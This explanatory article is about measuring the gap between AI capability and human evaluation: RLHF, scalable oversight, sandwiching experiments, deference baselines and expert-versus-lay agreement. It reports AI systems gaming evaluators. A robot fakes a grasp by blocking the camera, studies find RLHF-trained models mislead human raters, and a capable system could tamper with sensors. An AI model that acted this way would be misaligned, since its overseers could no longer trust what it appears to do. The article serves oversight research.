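# Measuring when AI capability outruns human evaluation of AI outputs

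## How the gap between a model and its evaluators is put into numbers

Developers use many judgments of whether an answer, summary or program is good to train language models and to check them before release. This works only while the evaluator, whether a person or another model, can tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as models improve. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares the evaluator to a student grading the teacher's solution, and notes that most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong but few can do so for doctoral-level work.

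The capability gap is the difference in skill between a model and its evaluator, measured on a stated scale. To measure how the gap affects the evaluator's verdicts, researchers need cases whose correct verdict they already know. This ground truth comes from an answer key, unit tests (small checks that run a program and compare its results with the expected ones), or experts who work without a time limit.

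### How human judgments train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgments into a training signal. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training software agents for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it. The agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The agent then trained by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model, and contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. The reward model saves labour because trial-and-error learning needs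 far more ratings than people can supply. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and predicts the chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit people's choices.

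*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step recipe for training language models that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by showing it good answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where human approval matters less.

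None of the three steps requires anyone to establish that an answer is true. The reward model predicts approval, which makes it, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake evaluators make. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater would answer at random. Such random errors do limited harm, because they favour no particular behaviour and tend to cancel over many comparisons. A mistake that most evaluators make in the same direction does more harm, because the reward model learns it as a preference and training then pushes the model towards it.

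OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but they could do this only because they could see that the robot's hand was empty.

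### From too little time to too little skill

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the general problem its name, using "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the text. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers care about how happy a user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy those by sweeping the mess under the rug. The evaluator in this example is competent but lacks the time to inspect everything. The paper therefore proposed ways to use less of the evaluator's time, such as an agent that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and learns to predict it on the rest.

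Six years later, the emphasis had moved to the evaluator's skill. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Under that definition, an evaluator can fail even with unlimited time. A newer name, "amplified oversight", stresses the use of AI to extend human judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent.

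Lack of time and lack of skill can produce the same error rate, so it matters which of them an experiment imposes. Bowman and colleagues tested "sandwiching", a design that places a model between non-experts and experts, on two tasks that show the difference. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions, many of which call for specialist knowledge that most people lack, so a poor score mostly reflects missing knowledge. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any educated adult can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but the experimenters allowed only five minutes, so a poor score mostly reflects lack of time.

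*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes evaluators' mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and their inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental. For the latter it cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. This is good evidence that more time does not always solve the problem. The two categories can overlap, though. Huyen points out that checking a coherent summary of a book may mean reading the book and perhaps learning something about its subject, so a lack of skill can also be a need for much more time.

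### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

In the simplest measurement an output is either right or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and its evaluator accepts 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, on average:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
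| Output is wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 77.5%. It is the only one of these figures that needs no ground truth, so developers can always get it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 10 out of 25, or 40%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects, here 60%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the true negative rate. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the evaluator judges correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, here 82.5%.

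The false positive rate is different from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, though the two are easily confused. That share is the same 10 wrong outputs divided by the 77.5 that passed, or about 13%. It matters to a user who sees only accepted outputs, while a researcher who wants to know how well the evaluator finds errors needs the 40% false positive rate.

Unlike the figures above, a comparison with the deference baseline shows whether the evaluator was worth having. This baseline is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by accepting every model output, so it equals the model's own accuracy. Here that is 75%, and the evaluator beats it by 7.5 points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should hold every oversight method to this standard. An evaluator beats the baseline exactly when it rejects more wrong outputs than right ones,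 and here it rejects 15 wrong outputs and 7.5 right ones per 100 outputs.

A false positive rate also depends on both the evaluator and the model being judged. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a model used to check another model can be excellent at catching randomly chosen errors and still miss the ones the other model tends to make. The test errors therefore have to come from the model being judged.

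### The same evaluator after the model improves

Suppose the model improves until it is right 95% of the time, and the evaluator still accepts 90% of right outputs but now accepts 70% of wrong ones, up from 40%. A rise like that is realistic. When Zhou and colleagues had one language model check other models' mathematical solutions, it caught 68% of a weak model's errors and 17% of a strong model's. Errors also become rare as models improve, which makes evaluation harder for humans because inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes.

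| | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deference baseline | 75% | 95% |
| Approval rate | 77.5% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 82.5% | 87% |
| Verdicts compared with deference | 7.5 points above | 8 points below |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | about 13% | about 4% |

The measures give conflicting results. Verdicts became more accurate, and users are better off because the outputs that reach them contain fewer errors. But the evaluator now catches half the share of errors it caught before, and its verdicts are less accurate than accepting every output would be. Because the same results could be reported as "oversight improved" or "oversight failed", a study has to name its measure.

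Nearly all of the users' gain comes from the improved model. Without an evaluator, 5% of its outputs would be wrong. The evaluator lowers that share by about one percentage point but discards 9.5 correct outputs in every 100. With the weaker model, the same evaluator cut the share of errors from 25% to 13%.

A score below deference also doesn't prove that the evaluator has got worse. Had the false positive rate stayed at 40%, verdicts on the improved model would have been 88.5% accurate, still well below the 95% that deference would score. An evaluator with those fixed error rates falls below deference once the model's accuracy passes about 86%. At 95%, it would score below deference even if it caught all 5 errors in 100 outputs, because it would also reject 9.5 correct ones.

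This is not necessarily a reason to dismiss the evaluator, because plain accuracy treats a needless rejection and an accepted error as equally bad. With the improved model, the evaluator stops 1.5 errors per 100 outputs but makes 9.5 needless rejections, so it is worth using if an accepted error is more than about six times as harmful as a needless rejection. Errors are probably not that harmful when the model drafts emails, but they easily might be when it prescribes drugs.

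### What "outrun" can mean

People who say AI has outrun its evaluators may be describing any of four situations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the mildest form of this gap, the model does the task better than the evaluator would. The evaluator's verdicts can still be reliable, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, anyone can multiply two primes to confirm a factorization that they could never have found. Even where checking is hard, an evaluator who is weaker overall may be more accurate on the cases where the model is weak. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared an AI rater with human raters at fact-checking. The AI rater was more accurate than a typical person overall, but less accurate than people on the cases where its confidence was low.

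Verdicts that fall below the deference baseline are more serious, and they occur in experiments as well as in worked examples. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, so disagreeing with the model meant rejecting its output. The model was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after talking with the model, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying its answers. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a larger shortfall in a lie-detection experiment, where participants who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were right 76% of the time.

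An evaluator who would be more accurate by deferring to the model may still have some ability to spot errors. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. An evaluator with no ability to spot errors would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. The usual measure of this ability is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of right outputs accepted. Random guessing scores 50%. The evaluator in the worked example drops from 75% to 60%, so it can still partly tell right from wrong even when deferring would be more accurate. Someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time gives verdicts that are 95% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that the models they used as checkers did worse than chance on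 hard reasoning problems in ordinary language.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes an evaluator's sensitivity (its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work) from its criterion (its readiness to reject). In 4,551 judgments by language models on compliance tasks, elaborate records of how the work was done made some evaluators reject correct work, but did not make evaluators miss errors. Anyone who tracked only the approval rate would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the work had got worse.

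In the last situation, approval rises over time while correctness does not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this by distinguishing an output's true correctness, the verdict of a person with three to ten minutes to check it, and the automatic proxy for such verdicts used to train the model. They reported that RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 and 6.0 points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, with barely any gain in correctness.

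The worked example shows why developers could overlook this. Suppose the first model's accuracy stays at 75% but training makes its mistakes more convincing, so that the false positive rate rises from 40% to 70%. The approval rate rises from 77.5% to 85%, and about 21% of accepted outputs are now wrong. The model that improved had the same 70% false positive rate, but its approval rate was 89% and 4% of its accepted outputs were wrong. Approval rose in both cases, so without a ground truth the developers would have little evidence of which model they had trained.

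## Sandwiching experiments, which place a model between non-experts and experts

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts try to get good work from a model that is better than they are at a task. Experts who are better than the model then check the results. The non-experts stand in for future supervisors of an AI that outperforms everyone at some task, and the experts' judgments provide the ground truth for whether the supervision worked.

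### The proposal and its rules

Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3's training text contained far more medical knowledge than the people who answer health questions on Reddit have, but by default the model imitated a random internet user. It is hard to get the model to give its best advice if you can't tell which advice is best. Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no training signal independent of human judgment, unlike Go, where programs can learn from wins and losses.

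In one project Cotra outlined, software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to train it equally well. Another would compare economists or physicists with people who know very little about the subject. A translation project would start with people fluent in English and French, then switch to people who know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, or a way to split a hard judgment among many people.

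The model that the experts train is used only for comparison. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that the non-experts' attempt should not involve the experts or their data at all. This is because such help would not be available once a model had surpassed the experts.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles. The non-experts understand what the task requires but lack some of the skill or knowledge needed to do it or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most of the necessary skill but doesn't reliably use it when simply asked to do the task. The experts have all the necessary skill and take part only at the end.

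The experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to make the model perform well and test it, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. They may use any tool or technique except help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts then compare the resulting model with one trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, since nobody would be there to report a failure outside the laboratory.

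The protocol depends on distinguishing a model that lacks a skill from one that has the skill but doesn't apply it. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or some extra training on good data, would make it perform well. If a capable model still performs badly when simply asked to do the task, they call it misaligned on that task, and this is the only case in which better supervision can help.

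Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways for their own experiment. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or inspect its workings. They also used multiple-choice questions with an answer key instead of hiring experts. An answer key is much cheaper, but it can't show how well an expert would have done with the same model. It can also contain mistakes, and the researchers found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilot runs.

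### The 2022 experiment

Ten people took part. Five answered MMLU's exam questions, and five answered questions about QuALITY's stories with the five-minute limit. Their assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far weaker than current models. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it or any other resource.

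The researchers also tested the model alone. In the most successful version, it wrote 20 lines of reasoning for each question, a reward model picked one, and the model based its answer on that one.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, votes pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best version | 65.6% | 66.9% |
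| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the best version of the model alone by about ten points on both tasks. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and the expert figure on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The expert figures are rough because Bowman and colleagues took them from earlier work. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

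Participants devised their own ways to question the assistant. On MMLU, they came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them early. Others asked a separate true-or-false question about each answer option, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, the most useful request was for a quotation from the story, which participants could check themselves.

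Two of the researchers' choices affect how strong this evidence is. First, they excluded the strongest participant in each group. Without help, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the model. Neither was a non-expert relative to the model, so including them would have broken the design, but excluding them made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant didn't help. Second, the researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which tactics worked. A real overseer would not have this feedback. The feedback probably did little to raise the scores, because accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

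The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy, because sandwiching is supposed to produce methods that non-experts have good reason to trust. Access to the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, and without an answer key nobody would have known which were wrong.

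It is also doubtful that the model was clearly better than the non-experts on MMLU. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average unaided person, and the pooled votes of unaided people scored slightly higher than its best version. A person and a model of similar overall skill can do better together simply because they know different things.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

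Recchia and colleagues looked for this explanation in the data from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication by the original researchers, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced most of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to be associated with higher accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On QuALITY, they found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy.

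Message counts alone are weak evidence of whether talking to the model helps. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so longer conversations could correlate with wrong answers even if talking helped.

A rough calculation makes the explanation more persuasive. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%. If the same person stops guessing and copies a model that is right with probability m, their accuracy becomes:

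k + (1 − k) × m

With m set to 57.2%, the model's direct score on MMLU, the formula gives 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. They could have reached that score by catching only the errors that their own knowledge exposed. For QuALITY, the formula gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%, so they seem to have gained something more there, perhaps by checking quotations against the story. The formula assumes that the model is as accurate on questions a person doesn't know as on the others. It is probably less accurate on them, in which case questioning the model may have helped a little on MMLU too.

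This advantage shrinks as models improve, because the person's gain over the model alone is k × (1 − m). The gain is 18 points for the 2022 model and 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. It is zero if the model already answers correctly every question the person knows the answer to.

### Two tests with little knowledge to fall back on

Recchia and colleagues studied law, medicine and Lojban, which few participants knew, to reduce the influence of prior knowledge. Assisted people scored 71%, and the model alone scored 75%. The model was GPT-3.5 according to the paper's description of its methods, although an introductory passage mentions GPT-4. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. They received instructions on the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, including the separate true-or-false questions, so not knowing those tactics doesn't explain the result.

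Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand. In 72 of these cases, the participant finished with the right answer, a catch rate of 37.5%. On the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, participants finished with a wrong answer about 100 times, so their overall accuracy fell below the deference baseline.

Even that catch rate overstates the participants' ability to catch errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to the correct answer by itself. In another 12, the participant had made a lucky mistake, had learned nothing useful from the model, already knew the answer or had consulted an outside source. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which a participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the model said.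 A model whose wrong answers were consistent with one another would give such participants much less evidence that it was wrong.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, an arrangement close to a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, and only the lower score was significantly below the model's 75%. The researchers' planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned comparison, the arguments did make people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong.

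A second study gave people far more time and a way to check facts. It used GPT-4 and 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's written argument for its answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and the actual figure was again 75%. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its argument.

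The group with the extra questions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra questions may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More surprisingly, neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers, even though each person spent roughly 16 hours on research.

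The participants' estimates suggest why. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms several true statements in a long argument may come to trust its conclusion as well. A $15 bonus for each correct answer did not remove the effect in the second wave of participants.

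Another ten people answered the same questions using only web searches. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores. Still, non-experts with a browser were nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on these questions. Anyone who could tell when their own research was more reliable than GPT-4's argument would have scored higher than either, but on average the participants couldn't tell.

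These findings fit a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and do better on content creation tasks. They usually beat both people and AI alone when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

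Sandwiching experiments deliberately use a model that is more capable than the non-experts, which is the unfavourable case for combining the two. The 2022 success is therefore unusual, though less so on MMLU, where neither the model nor the non-experts were clearly stronger. The average loss also does not always appear, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

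### Making the non-experts artificially

A full sandwiching experiment is slow to set up. It needs a task on which the model beats the non-experts, experts who beat the model, and often weeks of sessions. Researchers therefore often create the gap in ability by handicapping participants. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving people who could do the task too little time, or keeping relevant facts from them.

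The five-minute limit on QuALITY is a handicap of this kind, but its weakness is that participants still understood the stories. When the assistant produced a quotation, they could find it in the text and judge whether it answered the question. Someone checking a proof in a branch of mathematics they have never studied can't make a comparable check. Success under a time limit therefore shows that a method saves reading time, but it is poor evidence that the method can make up for concepts the evaluator lacks.

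Hiding part of the text works in a similar way. The model might see a whole scientific paper while the evaluator sees only the abstract, or a few short passages that the model selects. Ground truth is then easy to get, because anyone who reads the whole paper can provide it. But many questions about a document can be answered from a single passage, so the model only has to find and show it. Questions that draw on several parts of the text are a better test, though a passage can mislead out of context. Neither version covers reasoning that is too difficult for the evaluator even with all the evidence.

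The quickest substitute for a human non-expert is a weaker model. An experiment that would take weeks with people then takes hours, so researchers can try many methods and keep the promising ones for human trials. However, a model's mistakes may differ from a person's. Two models from the same family may also differ only in skill. If the stronger one is doing its best to answer correctly, the weaker one should copy its answers, and a high score would not be evidence of oversight.

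Researchers can create a conflict by instructing the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer some of the time, or by corrupting its answers at random. The experiment then measures how well the weaker model catches these planted errors. Errors the stronger model makes while trying to be right may be harder or easier to notice.

### Non-experts specifying software

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, extended sandwiching from multiple-choice questions to long documents. They studied people who ask an AI to build a website but can neither fully specify what they want nor check the result. They evaluated the requirements document, which lists what the website should do, because judging the finished code takes more expertise and makes it hard to distinguish misunderstandings of what the user wanted from programming errors.

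For each of 37 real websites, the researchers had a language model write a requirements document, which they treated as what the user wanted. The user's opening request was much vaguer, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". Their system splits the project into five areas, including core functions and business rules, and divides these into smaller decisions. For each decision, the system offers options that the user can pick or rank, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the user's preference and revises the remaining questions to fit. At the end, a model writes a new requirements document from this record. The score is the share of the original document's requirements that the new one meets.

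| Model writing the document | Its coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The tree of decisions performed best with all three models. The paper's headline figure of 54% is the relative gain over ordinary chat with Gemini, where chat did unusually badly. The gain was 19% over Gemini's coding tool and under 4% over Claude's.

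Almost all of the participants were models. DeepSeek-R1, with the target document in its instructions, played the user, and another model scored the results. On questions where human annotators agreed with each other, the simulated user gave their answer 68% of the time, fairly close to the annotators' own agreement rate of 72%. The scoring model agreed well with two other models, but all three could share the same mistakes. One human non-expert used the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the conversation went on.

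Zhou and colleagues write that non-experts produced "expert-level" documents, but their comparison can't establish that because it includes no documents made under an expert's supervision. Even at the best average score, a third of the requirements were unmet.

This experiment also differs from the 2022 one in that the simulated user knows exactly what the website should do, and the difficulty is communicating it. A commenter on Cotra's post had compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter thought that centuries of practice had produced no good solution to that problem. A tree of simple choices may partly solve it. But an owner who has explained every wish may still be unable to tell whether the contract is sound, and the experiment with requirements documents does not test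 that ability.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions. Penalizing it whenever the user replied "don't care" raised the average score from 61.6% to 62.9% in a set-up with GPT-5. Adding a reward based on the target document raised the score to 65.9%. The larger gain relied on information that only the expert side of the experiment should have, so only the smaller gain would count under Cotra's rules.

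### When no expert stands above the model

Sandwiching stops working once a model outperforms every available expert, because nobody can then confirm that the non-experts succeeded. Cotra considered this case in an appendix, with the example of a model that picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts. Cotra's starting assumption is that methods developed in sandwiching experiments would probably keep working. If a method has helped people at several skill levels match those above them, in several fields and without borrowing expertise, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as the model passes the best human.

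Participants in the MMLU experiment may have done well by contributing knowledge that the model lacked. If so, this advantage would disappear as the model improves. A high score is therefore not enough to justify assuming that a method will work with stronger models. Researchers also need to know what produced the score and whether it would still do so with a stronger model.

Cotra suggested some checks for models beyond expert level. For example, researchers could give both analysts and ordinary people the best available aids, have each group train a stock-picking model, and see whether the two models behave alike. If the aids work, the supervisors' expertise should hardly matter. Similar behavior would be encouraging, but both groups might have made the same mistake, particularly if they relied on the same AI assistant.

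Hindsight could provide another check, since recognizing a good outcome is usually easier than producing one. For example, researchers could compare a model trained on people's judgments with one trained on which stocks actually rose over a year. This restores a ground truth but requires a long wait. Cotra regarded the method as a research tool and thought depending on it would be frightening, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes.

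The most speculative suggestion is to examine the model's internal workings for signs of whether it is trying to pick the right stocks. Cotra proposed developing tools for this on AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, and seeing whether professional players could learn something new from it. Players could confirm a lesson by winning more games with it, but people in a field without such a test would have to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounded.

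## Experts and non-experts judging the same AI outputs

Sandwiching experiments measure how well non-experts do with a model's help. In a simpler design without that help, specialists and lay judges rate the same outputs separately, and researchers compare the ratings. If the two groups agree, almost anyone can check the task. Otherwise, the size of the disagreement is an estimate of how much expertise checking now takes. The design also works for tasks without an answer key, such as comforting someone or advising a company, because the specialists' ratings serve as the ground truth.

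The estimate depends on how often specialists agree with each other. If lay judges agree with a specialist on 70% of outputs and two specialists agree on 95%, the lay judges fall well short. If two specialists also agree on only 70%, the lay judges may be doing about as well as anyone can.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose an expert and a lay judge both check the same 200 outputs. The expert accepts 150 and rejects 50. The lay judge accepts 135 of the outputs the expert accepted and 20 of those the expert rejected. They agree on 165 outputs, or 82.5%.

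Two people who accept most outputs will often agree even if neither reads them. The expert accepts 75% of the outputs and the lay judge 77.5%, so by chance alone they would agree about 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two judges cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.825 − 0.6375) / (1 − 0.6375), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the judges disagree systematically. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works for any number of judges.

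Agreement scores from 0.2 to 0.4 are conventionally called fair, those from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, and those above 0.6 substantial. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) call these labels arbitrary and instead use agreement among experts as their benchmark.

Kappa can fall as a model improves over time, even if the lay judge is as good as before at telling good outputs from bad. Suppose the model improves until the expert rejects only 10 of the 200 outputs, while the lay judge still accepts 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Raw agreement rises to 88.5%, but kappa falls to 0.29. Someone who tracked only kappa might conclude that the outputs had become too hard for lay judges to evaluate, when errors had only become rarer.

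### Questions chosen to separate experts from everyone else

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure this kind of gap. They looked for questions that specialists could answer and that skilled people from other fields mostly could not, even with web access. Specialists with doctoral-level training scored 65% and the skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so web access did little to make up for the non-experts' lack of training.

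The participants answered questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers. Still, someone who can't find the answer with a search engine usually has little basis for rejecting the one a model gives. The 31-point gap also doesn't show how much expertise answering science questions generally takes, because the makers selected questions that would produce a gap.

Models have since passed both groups. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. The human scores come from the wider set, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough that when an expert and the model disagree, the expert is more likely to be wrong. If an expert is right 65% of the time, a model is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about 93% of the time.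 An expert's unaided answer is therefore no longer a useful ground truth for judging the model's answers on such questions.

### Judging comfort and advice

Most things people ask of chatbots have no answer key, and emotional support is a well-studied example. Kumar and colleagues had three communication specialists, groups of crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the responses in 200 text conversations where one person describes a problem to another. The 21 measures included whether a response validated the person's emotions or gave unrequested advice. People wrote all of the responses, so the study is only indirect evidence about judging chatbots, though chatbots now perform the same task.

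The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of specialists and 0.33 between the crowd and the specialists. The crowd also gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 measures. One response included the remark that "we all wish things were different", which the specialists considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the specialists found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, but specialists never disagreed with each other in this way.

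Generous scores don't necessarily distort RLHF, because reward models usually learn from comparisons. If the crowd overrated every response by the same amount, the better response in each pair would still rank higher. The confusion over dismissive responses is more harmful, since it can lead raters to prefer the worse response.

Kumar and colleagues also conclude that training crowd workers does not close the gap, but their evidence is thin. Only one of their four sets of conversations was judged by workers with substantial training, which lasted up to an hour. Those workers' agreement with the specialists was 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37 on the set's three measures, all above the overall median of 0.33. The 0.70, for warmth and concern, was higher than the agreement between any two specialists. The set's short exchanges and three-point scale may explain the better results, but the training could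 also have helped.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test using Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 replied to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored nearly 9,000 replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people). The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default replies, but the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite.

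The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, about three per reply. Two annotators from a university counselling programme also rated 60 of those replies. The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both trained annotators had marked. Lay judges rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the study's preset standard. A developer who trained a model on these helpfulness ratings would have almost no signal about how readily the model should take the user's side.

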